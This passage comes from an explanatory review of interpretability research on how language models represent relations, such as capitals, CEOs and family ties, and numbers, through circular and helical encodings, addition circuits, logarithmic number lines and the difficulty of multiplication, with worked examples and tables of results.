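| Company to CEO | 287 | 6% | 31% |

Average faithfulness was 78% for linguistic relations, 64% for common sense (such as the colour of a fruit) and 48% for facts. It was highest, at 83%, for stereotyped associations such as the gender of an occupation, but most of these relations have only two possible answers, so guessing would score well.

The shift alone, b ≈ a + c, did much worse than the full map in all four groups. This doesn't contradict the experiment with capitals in GPT2-Medium, because this test is harder. The shift has to map the hidden state at the subject's position in an earlier layer to the final hidden state at another position. In the capitals experiment, the researchers added a vector at the position where the model was about to answer, after the model had copied the country to that position.

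The edits show that the model uses the directions in W. They succeed more often than the map predicts the correct answer, perhaps because an edit depends only on the difference b′ − b, so any error in c cancels.

### Relations that resist the map

GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods reproduced more than 6% of these answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that relations whose answers are names of people or companies have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly in a single layer. The number of possible answers can't be the whole explanation, though, because the linear methods reproduced up to 69% of the model's answers for antonyms, which have 95 possible answers, but only up to 15% for Pokémon evolutions, which have 44.

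Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, with 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers. They propose that a relation is easy to decode when its answer is among the things the subject brings to mind. For example, a country's name readily brings its capital to mind, but a person's name rarely brings up their father's.

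To test this, they calculated Jacobians for the neutral prompt "{} is known for", filling the gap with subjects of the same type. They then applied the averaged Jacobian to a subject's hidden state to rank the tokens that the subject evokes without specifying a relation. Relations whose answers ranked higher tended to have more faithful maps, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. The correlation was between 0.42 and 0.69 in six other models. However, the maps for fathers, mothers and CEOs were still 26 to 38 percentage points less faithful than this ranking predicted, so the ranking does not fully explain why these relations are difficult.

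Some scores are also less meaningful than they look because both teams compare only the first token. In the relation between a person and their university, OLMo's first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people, so a map can match those answers without identifying any university. A score can also be low because the model confuses two people with similar names, even if its map for the relation is good. For the actor Barry Sobel, the highest-ranked tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which Rohweder and colleagues trace to the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel.

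Using derivatives may also cause errors. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) introduces a test that avoids the Jacobian. Across four datasets, it finds that linearity varies with the model, the layer and the wording of the relation.

### What the matrix and the added vector contribute

Xia and Kalita tested averaged Jacobians of this kind, without the added vector, on word forms in GPT-J. These matrices reached 90% faithfulness, close to the full map's 95%. On the other relations in the Bigger Analogy Test Set, dropping the vector lowered faithfulness from 61% to 40%.

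The contrast was sharper in some tests with Llama-7b. For the relation between things and their colours, averaged over several languages, the full map reached 70%, adding c without the matrix reached 45%, and the matrix alone reached only 19%. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone reached 56%, not far below the full map's 68%.

Part of the 90% for word forms may come from repeating the subject, because a stem can count as correct if it is also the first token of the model's own answer. In a check of GPT-J's plurals, the matrix put the complete word first in all 42 cases, but for nouns ending in "-ness" it put the complete word first in only 7 cases and a stem first in 35.

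Rohweder and colleagues instead swapped parts of the maps between relations. They chose 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. The map for capitals gave the right city for 12 of them. When they kept its c but replaced Wa with the corresponding term from the map for largest cities, it still gave 12 capitals. With c alone, it gave none. The matrix therefore supplied information about the country, and the added vector determined which of its cities the map gave. They found similar results for athletes' sports and playing positions.

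In these cases, the relation matrix isn't specific to the relation. The two relations in each pair are closely related, which may explain why their matrices are interchangeable, but *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) provides broader evidence. It tested each relation's map on the subjects of every other relation and found that the maps extracted broad properties shared by several relations. A collection of the maps could also be compressed heavily with little loss of accuracy. A model trained to represent many maps together generalised well to new arithmetic relations, but its generalisation to relations from general language was limited.

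So a good fit of b ≈ Wa + c doesn't show whether a relation is additive or multiplicative. For word forms, the prediction depends mostly on W. For capitals and largest cities, W is needed to get any answer, but c distinguishes the two relations.

### Offsets that appear in a subspace

Offsets can also fail because a hidden state encodes information unrelated to the relation. The hidden state for "boat" has to represent the word's meaning, spelling and grammar. Suppose three pairs in a relation have the offsets (1, 5), (1, −4) and (1, 2), where only the first coordinate concerns meaning. The first two offsets point in nearly opposite directions, but all three are identical once the second coordinate is removed.

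Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, looked for such directions in Llama-2-7b. Attention consists of many units called heads, and each head's weights determine what information it copies from one position to another. The same group had earlier identified *concept heads*, which copy a word's meaning, and *token heads*, which copy its literal form. The researchers summed the weight matrices of the 80 strongest concept heads into a single matrix L, and built a second matrix from the token heads in the same way. Multiplying a hidden state by L keeps mainly what the concept heads would copy.

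They then repeated the word2vec test. They put each country and capital after the words "She travelled to", took its hidden state, and checked whether L(Athens − Greece + China) was closer to L(Beijing) than to any other word in the task. In the best layer, accuracy was 80%, compared with 47% for the untransformed hidden states. The matrix from the token heads raised accuracy on changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding", from around 30% to around 80%.

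The candidates were only the words in the same task, which makes this easier than searching a whole vocabulary. But they included the question words, and many of the errors came from returning one of them. L doesn't strictly confine the hidden states to a subspace, because the sum over 80 heads uses every dimension. But accuracy held up when the researchers kept only the 256 strongest of its 4,096 directions.

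Feucht and colleagues speculate that their offsets may be the same vectors that the feed-forward networks add in GPT2-Medium. Nobody has tested this directly, and the two results come from different models.

A transformation of this kind can't make an exact offset work for symmetric relations, such as the one between "possible" and "impossible". As with marriage in TransE, the offset would have to be zero, so L would have to map both words to the same vector.

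### Relations as an interaction between two vectors

All the maps so far take a subject and produce an answer. A *bilinear* model instead takes both and calculates a score,

a·Mb,

where M is a matrix for the relation. The score should be 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it is false. RESCAL uses the same formula for knowledge graphs, and DistMult restricts it to a diagonal matrix.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, tested whether a transformer learns such a structure. They invented 1,000 families of ten people and trained small language models from scratch on sentences about husbands, wives, parents, children and siblings. For half of the families, they left out who was whose father or mother. A model could infer these facts from the others, because if a woman is a man's daughter, he is her father.

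All the models learned the training facts perfectly, but many failed on the missing ones. This failure is known as the *reversal curse*, where a model that has learned "A is the parent of B" often can't infer that B is A's child. With stronger *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights during training, some models got almost all the missing facts right.

The researchers then compared three *probes*, simple models meant to read a relation from the hidden states. One added the average offset, one used the Jacobian map b ≈ Wa + c, and one used the bilinear score. They tested the probes on families not used to build them. A probe that identified the family and the relation but did not use the subject would be right a third of the time. In a model that had overcome the reversal curse, the bilinear probe exceeded 95% accuracy in the middle layers, while the other two stayed near or below a third.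 The average offset worked only for husbands and wives.

The bilinear probe is more flexible than the others. Each hidden state has 896 numbers, so M has about 800,000 entries, and the researchers fitted it to both true and false pairs among 1,250 people. But the same probe scored poorly on a model that had memorised the facts without generalising, so flexibility alone doesn't explain its success. The bilinear score is itself the dot product of a with a linear transformation of b, so the Jacobian map's low score doesn't mean that no linear map is involved. The Jacobian map has to predict the model's final state, whereas the bilinear score only has to separate true pairs from false ones within a layer.

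Kim and colleagues also found that the structure in the model that had generalised behaves as the algebra predicts. Exchanging the rows and columns of M reverses a relation, turning "husband" into "wife", and multiplying the matrices for "mother" and "husband" gives one for "father". When they changed a fact in such a model, related facts changed too, which didn't happen in models without the bilinear structure. It is unclear whether language models trained on ordinary text develop the same structure, since such text rarely states family relations so completely and regularly.

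### What a failed steering vector means

Researchers often study a language model by adding a fixed vector, called a *steering vector*, to its hidden states to change its behaviour. The vector for capitals can be used this way. When GPT2-Medium is asked for the capital of Poland without a solved example, it starts a full sentence instead of giving the city immediately. Adding the vector raised the share of immediate correct answers from 5.6% to 33.0%.

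Because the vector is the same for every input, this method tests only whether a relation is additive in one layer and in the coordinates of the full hidden state. If it fails, the model may still represent the relation in another way. In the family trees, someone who tried only the average offset could have concluded that the model had learned nothing about parents, although the model answered more than 98% of the withheld questions correctly. A sensible next step would be to try the offset in other layers or after a transformation such as L, then a matrix, and then a bilinear score, testing each on pairs not used for fitting. A matrix can also fail for a relation the model has learned, as happens with CEOs in GPT-J.

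A relation's linear map can sometimes recover a fact from a hidden state even when the model outputs a different answer. Hernandez and colleagues stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and had GPT-J complete the sentence a third time. The true answer was the model's top prediction in 2% of 11,891 such prompts. When they applied the relation's linear map to the hidden state at the last "England", the true answer came first in 54% of cases and among the top three in 71%.

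## Numbers in language models: circles, number lines and addition

In the previous section, a language model had to map one subject to one answer. A sum such as 37 + 48 has two inputs, and how hard it is to compute depends on how the model encodes numbers. On a number line, where a number's position is proportional to its value, adding the two positions gives the sum. The language models that researchers have examined most closely seem instead to add with an encoding that places each number on several circles.

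### Adding angles

A *circular encoding* with period T places the number x at an angle of 360° × x/T. With a period of 10, each unit is a turn of 36°, so the angle gives the last digit, and 37 and 47 share a point. With a period of 100, each unit is a turn of 3.6°, and the angle gives the last two digits. To add two numbers, one adds their angles:

| | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 252° | 133.2° |
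| 48 | 288° | 172.8° |
| Sum of the angles | 540°, or 180° after a full turn | 306° |
| Number at this angle | 5 | 85 |

An embedding contains coordinates rather than angles. The point at angle θ has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), and the coordinates for the sum of two angles are

cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ,
sin(θ + φ) = sin θ cos φ + cos θ sin φ.

On the circle of period 10, 37 is at (−0.31, −0.95) and 48 is at (0.31, −0.95). The angle-addition formulas give (−1, 0), which is the point for 5, the last digit of their sum, 85. Adding the two vectors instead gives (0, −1.9), which points in the average direction of the two numbers (270°) rather than the direction of their sum (180°).

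The formulas become shorter if each point is written as the complex number cos θ + i sin θ. Let F(x) be the list of these complex numbers for x, one for each period. Then

F(x + y) = F(x) ⊙ F(y),

where ⊙ multiplies the lists component by component. The encoding is a homomorphism, like the logarithm, but it turns addition into multiplication instead of multiplication into addition. There is no equally simple rule for the product xy.

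When numbers are represented as points on circles, adding a fixed number is a rotation. A relation matrix can represent this rotation but an offset can't, just as no single offset could represent "next month". When both numbers vary, the model has to multiply coordinates of one by coordinates of the other.

Using several periods protects against errors. The circle of period 100 could distinguish all numbers from 0 to 99 by itself, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so an error of 10° turns 85 into about 88. On the circle of period 10, the same error is less than a third of a unit, so the last digit is still clearly 5. Together, the two circles give 85. Distinguishing 85 from 185 requires a longer period or some other measure of size.

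### A helix in three models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for this encoding in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. All three can add two numbers between 0 and 99, with accuracies of 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. The researchers modelled the hidden state at the number a as

h(a) ≈ C·(a, cos(360°a/2), sin(360°a/2), …, cos(360°a/100), sin(360°a/100)),

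where C is a matrix they fitted by regression. The list in brackets has nine entries, one for the value of a and two each for circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle forms a helix, like a coiled spring, and they use the same word for a line combined with four circles.

A good fit doesn't prove that the model uses the circles. To test this, they ran a model on a sum a′ + b, replaced the hidden state at a′ with the fitted helix for a, and measured how much the score of the answer a + b rose. This method is called *activation patching*. For comparison, they also inserted the actual hidden state for a and several other approximations of it. One of these used *principal components*, the directions in which the hidden states vary most. The table gives the rise in GPT-J's score at the best layer:

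| Inserted at the number's position | a + b | a − 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual hidden state | 8.34 | 7.45 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 6.52 |
| Principal components | 6.13 | 6.16 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 | 2.93 |

The helix produces 86% of the full effect for addition, and most of this comes from the circles. The fit also works for numbers left out of the regression. When the researchers assigned the numbers to the helix in random order, the helix had no effect, so the formula can't fit just any arrangement of numbers. Removing the helix's directions from the hidden state harmed addition about as much as removing the whole hidden state. In three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the principal components did better than the helix, so GPT-J's hidden states must contain other information about numbers.

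### The Clock algorithm

Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier found that small transformers trained on *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, add by combining angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that large language models use a version of this *Clock algorithm* for ordinary sums. In GPT-J, it has four steps:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own positions in the text.
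2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b.
4. The feed-forward networks in layers 19 to 27 use this helix to raise the score of the right answer.

Patching supports this sequence. At some layers, replacing the hidden state at the last position with the nine-term helix for a + b worked better than replacing it with 27 principal components. GPT-J also solved 80% of the test sums using only about 1% of its *neurons*, the individual units of the feed-forward networks, with all the others held at their average values. The inputs to these neurons rise and fall with a, b and a + b, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

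GPT-J's mistakes also fit this picture. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. In both cases the last digit was right, as expected if the short circles worked and the longer one was misread. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that the model was failing to carry.

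The third step is the least certain. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the model uses trigonometric identities like the ones above, but they couldn't isolate this calculation. Small transformers can also add on circles by a different method, the Pizza algorithm. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for a + b explained less of the computation than in the other two models, possibly because Llama's feed-forward networks have a different design.

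### Why a number line would be less accurate

A model with a number line could add by summing positions. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested how well this would work in GPT-J. They fitted a line to the first 50 principal components of its hidden states for the numbers 0 to 99, and the fit was nearly perfect (R² = 0.997). They then added the positions of two numbers and checked whether the result was closest to the position of the correct sum. For sums up to 100, this succeeded less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

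Even an R² of 0.997 leaves errors large enough to make most sums wrong. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 29, so the typical error is about 1.6. If the errors of two numbers are independent, they combine to about 2.2. The result rounds to the correct sum only if it is within 0.5 of it, which happens about 18% of the time with normally distributed errors.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the circles act as a kind of error-correcting code. Their test, which they call preliminary, covers only the number line they could extract from one layer of GPT-J. It shows that this line is too imprecise for addition, but training might have produced a more precise one if the model had relied on it.

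### Months and weekdays

Months and weekdays repeat, so circles seem well suited to representing them. Joshua Engels and colleagues found such circles in the hidden states of several language models, with the seven days or twelve months in order around each circle. A model could then answer "What month is six months after August?" by moving halfway round the circle of months.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, show that Llama 3.1 8B uses a different method. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8, since August is the eighth month, and then converts 14 to February. The same mechanism adds hours, weekdays and ordinary numbers. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the work, calls this mechanism a "general-purpose addition module".

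The researchers first located where the model does the addition, by searching for a few directions in the hidden state at the last position that carry only one piece of information, such as the starting month. Copying this part of the hidden state from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December, two months after October. Just before the feed-forward network in layer 18, they could swap the starting month, or the number of months to add, with over 95% accuracy. Just after it, accuracy for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and they could swap the answer instead. The pattern was similar for weekdays, hours and sums.

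They then looked for the circles that Engels and colleagues had described, and found them at the word for the month or day throughout the layers. But at the last position, where the addition takes place, they found no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The model therefore seems to calculate the answer before it arranges the possible answers in a circle.

Copying hidden states between tasks provides the most direct evidence that the intermediate result is a number. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the hidden state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. This kind of copying gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time in all three cyclic tasks. For months, it did so about as often as the model answers ordinary questions correctly. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into a sum made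 the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across such cases, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, over 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month.

These transplants also distinguish 3 from 15, which both correspond to March. On a circle of months they would be the same point, so the model can't yet have reduced the sum to a month. In 63% of the cases where the model gave the wrong month, such as twenty months after October, the transplant still produced the right sum. Many of the model's errors must therefore arise when it converts the sum to a month.

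In another test, the researchers trained probes on ordinary addition problems alone to read the angles of a sum on circles of period 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then changed these angles while the model was answering questions about months, weekdays or hours. For example, the sum for "four months after March" is 7, so changing the angles to those for 6 should change the answer from July to June. This shifted the model's predictions towards the intended answers in all three tasks, but the researchers had to enlarge the circles tenfold. They take this as a sign that the circles alone may not fully determine the answer. A personal web page, *Algorithms in a real LLM*, reports an independent reproduction with success rates of 60% for sums, 55% for weekdays and 65% for months.

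### The neurons that add

Feucht and colleagues traced layer 18's addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in its feed-forward network. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in the layer instead left accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons form one group for each period, and the outputs of each group add up to a vector that points to the sum on the corresponding circle.

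The short circles help the model get the parity of its answer right. One neuron with a period of 2 responds when the sum is odd, and another responds when both numbers are even. Removing just these two neurons made the model more likely to give neighbouring answers, which have the wrong parity.

The design of these neurons may also help with the step missing from the account of GPT-J. Each neuron in Llama calculates two weighted sums of the hidden state, applies a non-linear function to one of them, and multiplies the result by the other sum. It can therefore compute terms similar to the cos θ cos φ in the formula for adding angles. In the cyclic tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one factor for the starting point and the other for the amount to add. For example, in a neuron with period 5, one factor responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the number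 of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5.

Feucht and colleagues offer this use of multiplication as a hypothesis. In ordinary sums, both factors of all 28 neurons respond to both numbers, perhaps because the model has already begun to combine them before layer 18. The detailed evidence comes from one model, covers only forward steps such as "six months after", and doesn't show how the model turns 14 into February.

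### Circles from the statistics of text

As Karkada and colleagues showed for word embeddings, the circle of months can arise from word co-occurrence, without any arithmetic. The symmetry behind it is that the co-occurrence of months i and j, written f(i − j), depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Multiplying the table of these values by a cosine wave therefore gives the same wave again:

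Σⱼ f(i − j) cos(30°j) = λ cos(30°i), with λ = Σ_d f(d) cos(30°d),

where d runs over the twelve possible differences between months. The cosine is one of the table's eigenvectors, and the sine is another with the same weight λ. An embedding that keeps both places month i at an angle of 30° × i on a circle. The same kind of argument applies to years and places, which form open curves and surfaces rather than closed circles.

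Researchers look for repeating patterns in number embeddings by taking the embeddings of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and measuring how strongly the coordinates rise and fall with each period. A *Fourier spike* at period 10 means that the coordinates vary more strongly with that period than with neighbouring ones. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found the same dominant periods in models from different families. Number embeddings were also more similar across models than the embeddings of random word pieces were.

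In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found spikes at 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including classical word embeddings such as GloVe. The spikes even appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. A spike alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a useful circle.

To see why, suppose that an embedding has only one coordinate, which rises by 0.1 with each number, plus an extra 1 for odd numbers. The coordinate has a clear rhythm of period 2, but from 0 to 999 the steady rise adds up to about 100, so the values for even and odd numbers overlap almost everywhere and no single threshold separates them. Fu and colleagues prove more generally that a spike is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to read a number's remainder, such as its last digit.

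They trained models with about 300 million parameters on the same text and tested whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85 and word2vec scored 29. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a larger spike than the transformer but scored no better than chance.

Changing the training text showed where the readable digits come from. The spikes remained in every version, but the transformer's scores varied widely:

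| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each passage | 77.2 |
| Passages of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most one number in each passage | 45.0 |
| Passages of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Sequences of numbers swapped between passages | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, with the same overall frequencies | Chance |

How often each number appears is enough to produce a spike, but making the digits readable also requires information about which words and other numbers appear nearby. This agrees with Karkada and colleagues' general explanation, although the experiments don't show that numbers have the same symmetry as months.

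Training on arithmetic can also make remainders readable from embeddings. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, the embeddings gave almost perfect scores for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. These models read three digits at a time, so they had to calculate each part of the answer modulo 1,000. Models trained on sums small enough to fit in a single token did not have to do this, and their scores stayed near chance. In base 15, the readable remainders were those for 3, 5 and 15, so the periods depend on the base in which numbers are written.

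### Logarithmic or linear spacing

Circles do not explain how a model represents a number's overall size. If the model uses a line, the numbers may be evenly spaced, or they may get closer together as they grow, as on a logarithmic scale.

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, compared the positions of numbers around successive powers of ten. Their scaling index measures the ratio of each gap to the previous one, such as the gap from 100 to 1,000 relative to the gap from 10 to 100. The index is 10 if the numbers are evenly spaced and 1 if they are spaced logarithmically. Along the first principal component, it was between 0.54 and 1.33 in six models, so the spacing was roughly logarithmic or even more compressed.

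The result depends on the direction measured. When the researchers looked for a direction that tracks the numbers' values instead, the index ranged from 1.15 to 14.87, though the highest value is very uncertain. The numbers were also poorly ordered along the first principal component in Llama 3.1 8B, with a rank correlation of 0.41, compared with at least 0.93 in the other five models.

The length of the written number may cause part of the compression. A number's logarithm increases almost in step with its digit count, so a model that represented only length would appear to have a logarithmic line. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues used strings of random letters, ordered mainly by length. In Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B, the strings formed a similarly compressed line with a rank correlation of 0.89. However, this line explained much less of the variation in the hidden states than the number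 line did.

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained linear probes to predict log₂ x, because the values themselves covered too wide a range, from two digits to ten. The predictions correlated strongly with the true logarithms, and non-linear probes did no better. "Linearly" in the title refers to the probe, so these results don't conflict with a logarithmic line. The probes were imprecise, coming within 1% of the true number less than half the time at every layer.

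*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for compression. Under Weber's law, how easily people can tell two quantities apart depends on their ratio, so 10 and 11 are as easy to distinguish as 100 and 110. Cacioli measured the distances between the hidden states of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, differences in the numbers' logarithms predicted these distances better than differences in their values at all 16 later layers. The logarithm accounted for 55% to 63% of the variance in distance and the number of digits for 8% to 15%, so the number of digits doesn't seem to be the main cause of the compression.

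Cacioli attributes the compression to how often numbers appear in text. Small numbers are much more common than large ones, so a system with limited precision does best to use most of it for them. In six million mentions of whole numbers, frequency fell roughly as a power of the number's size, as this explanation requires. But the study didn't change the frequencies and retrain a model, so it shows only that the two patterns occur together.

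The study provides little evidence about circles. Cacioli planned to test for repeating patterns only if the other formulas fitted badly, and they didn't. Of the 16 test numbers above 10, all except the number 15 are multiples of 10. Multiples of 10 all fall at the same point on circles of period 2, 5 and 10, so these circles could hardly have affected the distances between them.

### Measurements that would decide

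Most of these findings are compatible, because a hidden state with thousands of coordinates can contain both a logarithmic line for rough size and circles for exact digits. Distances between widely spaced numbers mostly reveal the line, while tests on consecutive numbers reveal the circles. Zhu and colleagues' imprecise probes and GPT-J's failure to add along a line both suggest that the line does not encode exact digits.

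Findings still conflict on the shape of the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the first principal component in GPT-J is nearly straight from 0 to 99, with a break at 100. On a logarithmic line, the distance from 1 to 10 would equal the distance from 10 to 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark used a different model from Cacioli's, an early layer and a narrower range of numbers, and any of these could explain the conflicting results.

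To settle this, researchers could take every whole number from 0 to 999 in the same model, layer and sentence, fit the value, its logarithm, the number of digits and the circles together, and test the fit on numbers left out of it. Comparing the step from 95 to 99 with the step from 99 to 103 would help separate the logarithm from the number of digits, because the two steps are about equal on a logarithmic scale but only the second adds a digit. Comparing 40 with 45 and 50 would help separate a line from a circle of period 10, because a line places 40 closer to 45 than to 50, while the circle places 40 and 50 at the same point.

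Even a clear result would not show which parts the model uses. Zhu and colleagues added their probe's direction to the hidden states of Mistral-7B. At the best layers, this increased the model's answer to a sum in 73% of cases, counting a rise of any size. Cacioli pushed hidden states along a direction for size while a model compared two quantities. In an early layer of Llama, this changed the answers about four times as much as pushing in a random direction. In a later layer, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it changed them only 1.2 times as much. The direction came from a probe with 4,096 weights fitted to 26 numbers, so another direction might have worked better.

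A stronger test would change one part of the encoding at a time, on both addition and comparison tasks. Rotating the period-10 circle by half a turn should change the last digit of a sum by 5 but not its approximate size. Moving a number along the logarithmic line should affect comparisons, and should affect exact sums only if the model also uses the line to add.

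## Multiplying numbers: why the same encodings do not help

A language model that represents numbers as points on circles can add them by adding their angles. Multiplication has no equally simple rule on circles, and models that add well often multiply badly. Some researchers attribute this to the encoding. Others, who have trained models to multiply almost perfectly with digits on circles, attribute it to the way models usually learn.

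### The product of two angles

On a circle of period T, the number x is at 360° × x/T and the product xy is at 360° × xy/T, which is y times the angle of x. Multiplying by a fixed y can be easy. For example, 37 on the circle of period 50 and its double, 74, on the circle of period 100 are both at 266.4°, so a relation matrix could double a number by copying its coordinates from the first circle to the second. But in z = xy, y varies, so the model would have to multiply the angle of x by a different number for each y.

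Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, argue that a model with circular encodings has to go back to digits to multiply. They consider circles whose periods are powers of ten. For 37 × 48, the model would need four steps:

1. *Decode.* On the circle of period 100, 37 is at 133.2°, of which the 3 contributes 108° and the 7 contributes 25.2°. The circle of period 10 gives the 7 alone, so the model can subtract its share and recover the 3.
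2. *Multiply the digits* and add the products that belong to the same place, an operation called convolution. The units give 7 × 8 = 56, the tens 7 × 4 + 3 × 8 = 52 and the hundreds 3 × 4 = 12.
3. *Carry.* The 56 leaves 6 and carries 5, the tens become 57, which leaves 7 and carries 5, and the hundreds become 17. The result is 1776.
4. *Re-encode.* The model places 1776 at 216° on the circle of period 10, at 273.6° on the circle of period 100, and so on.

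A model could multiply every angle of 37 by every angle of 48 and separate the digits afterwards, instead of decoding the numbers first. Kreitner and colleagues show that this takes at least as much work as decoding first and amplifies rounding errors. They conclude that there is no shortcut, but they compare only these two methods and don't rule out all others.

### Whole numbers and decimals

Kreitner and colleagues also claim that multiplication is *non-local*, meaning each circle of the product depends on many circles of both factors. Addition is local because the period-10 circle of a sum depends only on the period-10 circles of the two numbers.

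The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a rule for computing one circle of the product uses so few circles of x that two different numbers, x₁ and x₂, give it the same input. For some number y*, x₁y* and x₂y* lie at different points on the product's circle. The rule gives the same output for both products, so at least one output must be wrong.

For whole numbers, such a y* need not exist. The numbers 37 and 47 share a point on the circle of period 10. Multiplying both by a whole number y gives products that differ by 10y, so they end in the same digit and also share a point. For example, 37 × 8 = 296 and 47 × 8 = 376. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of its factors, so the factors' points on this circle determine the product's point, just as they do for addition.

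Part of the claim still holds. The last two digits of a product depend on the last two digits of each factor, the last three on the last three, and so on, so longer circles need more information. The proof works as stated on the longest circle, where all numbers in the range have different positions and y* = 1 therefore separates any two of them. Decimals make the claim much stronger. Multiplying 37 and 47 each by y* = 0.1 gives 3.7 and 4.7, which lie at different points on the circle of period 10. Kreitner and colleagues include decimals in their experiments, so the gap in the proof matters less in that setting.

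How information spreads across circles also depends on their periods. Circles with periods of 7, 11 and 13 would distinguish 1,001 whole numbers, and a product's position on each circle would depend only on its factors' positions on the same circle. The model would still need to multiply those positions, and adding the two angles does not do this.

### Logarithms and their price

Logarithms turn products into sums, so Kreitner and colleagues tried taking the logarithm of each number before placing it on circles. For example, ln 37 ≈ 3.6109 and ln 48 ≈ 3.8712. Their sum is about 7.4821, which is the natural logarithm of 37 × 48 = 1776.

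The method requires high precision. If the sum of the logarithms is too large by 0.01, the result is 1776 × e^0.01 ≈ 1794, which is only 1% too high but wrong in the third digit. To round to 1776, the result must be within 0.5 of it, so the error in the logarithm must be below about 0.0003. For 99 × 99 = 9801, the limit is about 0.00005. The logarithmic lines that researchers have found in language models are far less precise, at least as measured with probes. A model could use such a line to estimate a product but would rarely get every digit right.

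Placing the logarithms on circles of several periods could provide the missing precision, just as short circles do for ordinary numbers. Multiplication would then be as easy as addition was before, but addition would become hard:

ln(x + y) = ln x + ln(1 + e^(ln y − ln x)).

The logarithm of a sum can be written as ln(a + b) = ln a + ln(1 + b/a). For 37 + 48, this gives 3.6109 + 0.8317 ≈ 4.4427, which is ln 85. The second term depends on the ratio of the two numbers, so the model has to undo the logarithms, add, and take a logarithm again. Zero and negative numbers also need separate treatment.

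Kreitner and colleagues also tried to build a model that stores both the ordinary and the logarithmic encoding and uses the right one for each operation, but they failed. They don't describe their attempts in detail, so it is hard to tell whether the idea or the training was at fault.

### Multiplication modulo a prime

In arithmetic modulo 7, one keeps only the remainder after division by 7. The powers of 3 then run through all the remainders except 0:

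| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The next power, 3⁶, gives 1 again, and the cycle repeats. The exponent is the *discrete logarithm* of the remainder, and 3 is a *generator*. To multiply 4 by 5, we add their exponents, 4 + 5 = 9, and subtract 6 because the cycle has length 6. The result is 3, the exponent of 6, which is the remainder of 20. If the six remainders lie on a circle in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, multiplying them means adding their angles. Unlike ordinary logarithms, these exponents are whole numbers, so small errors can be rounded away.

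Every prime modulus has a generator. Doshi, He and colleagues used this fact in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) to write down the weights of a two-layer network that multiplies correctly modulo any prime. They then trained such a network on half of all pairs modulo 97. It learned to multiply the remaining pairs, and its weights had the same form as the ones they had written down.

Transformers at first seemed to work differently. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) found that networks trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies equally, whereas those trained on modular addition used only a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) attributes this difference to the order in which researchers had listed the numbers.

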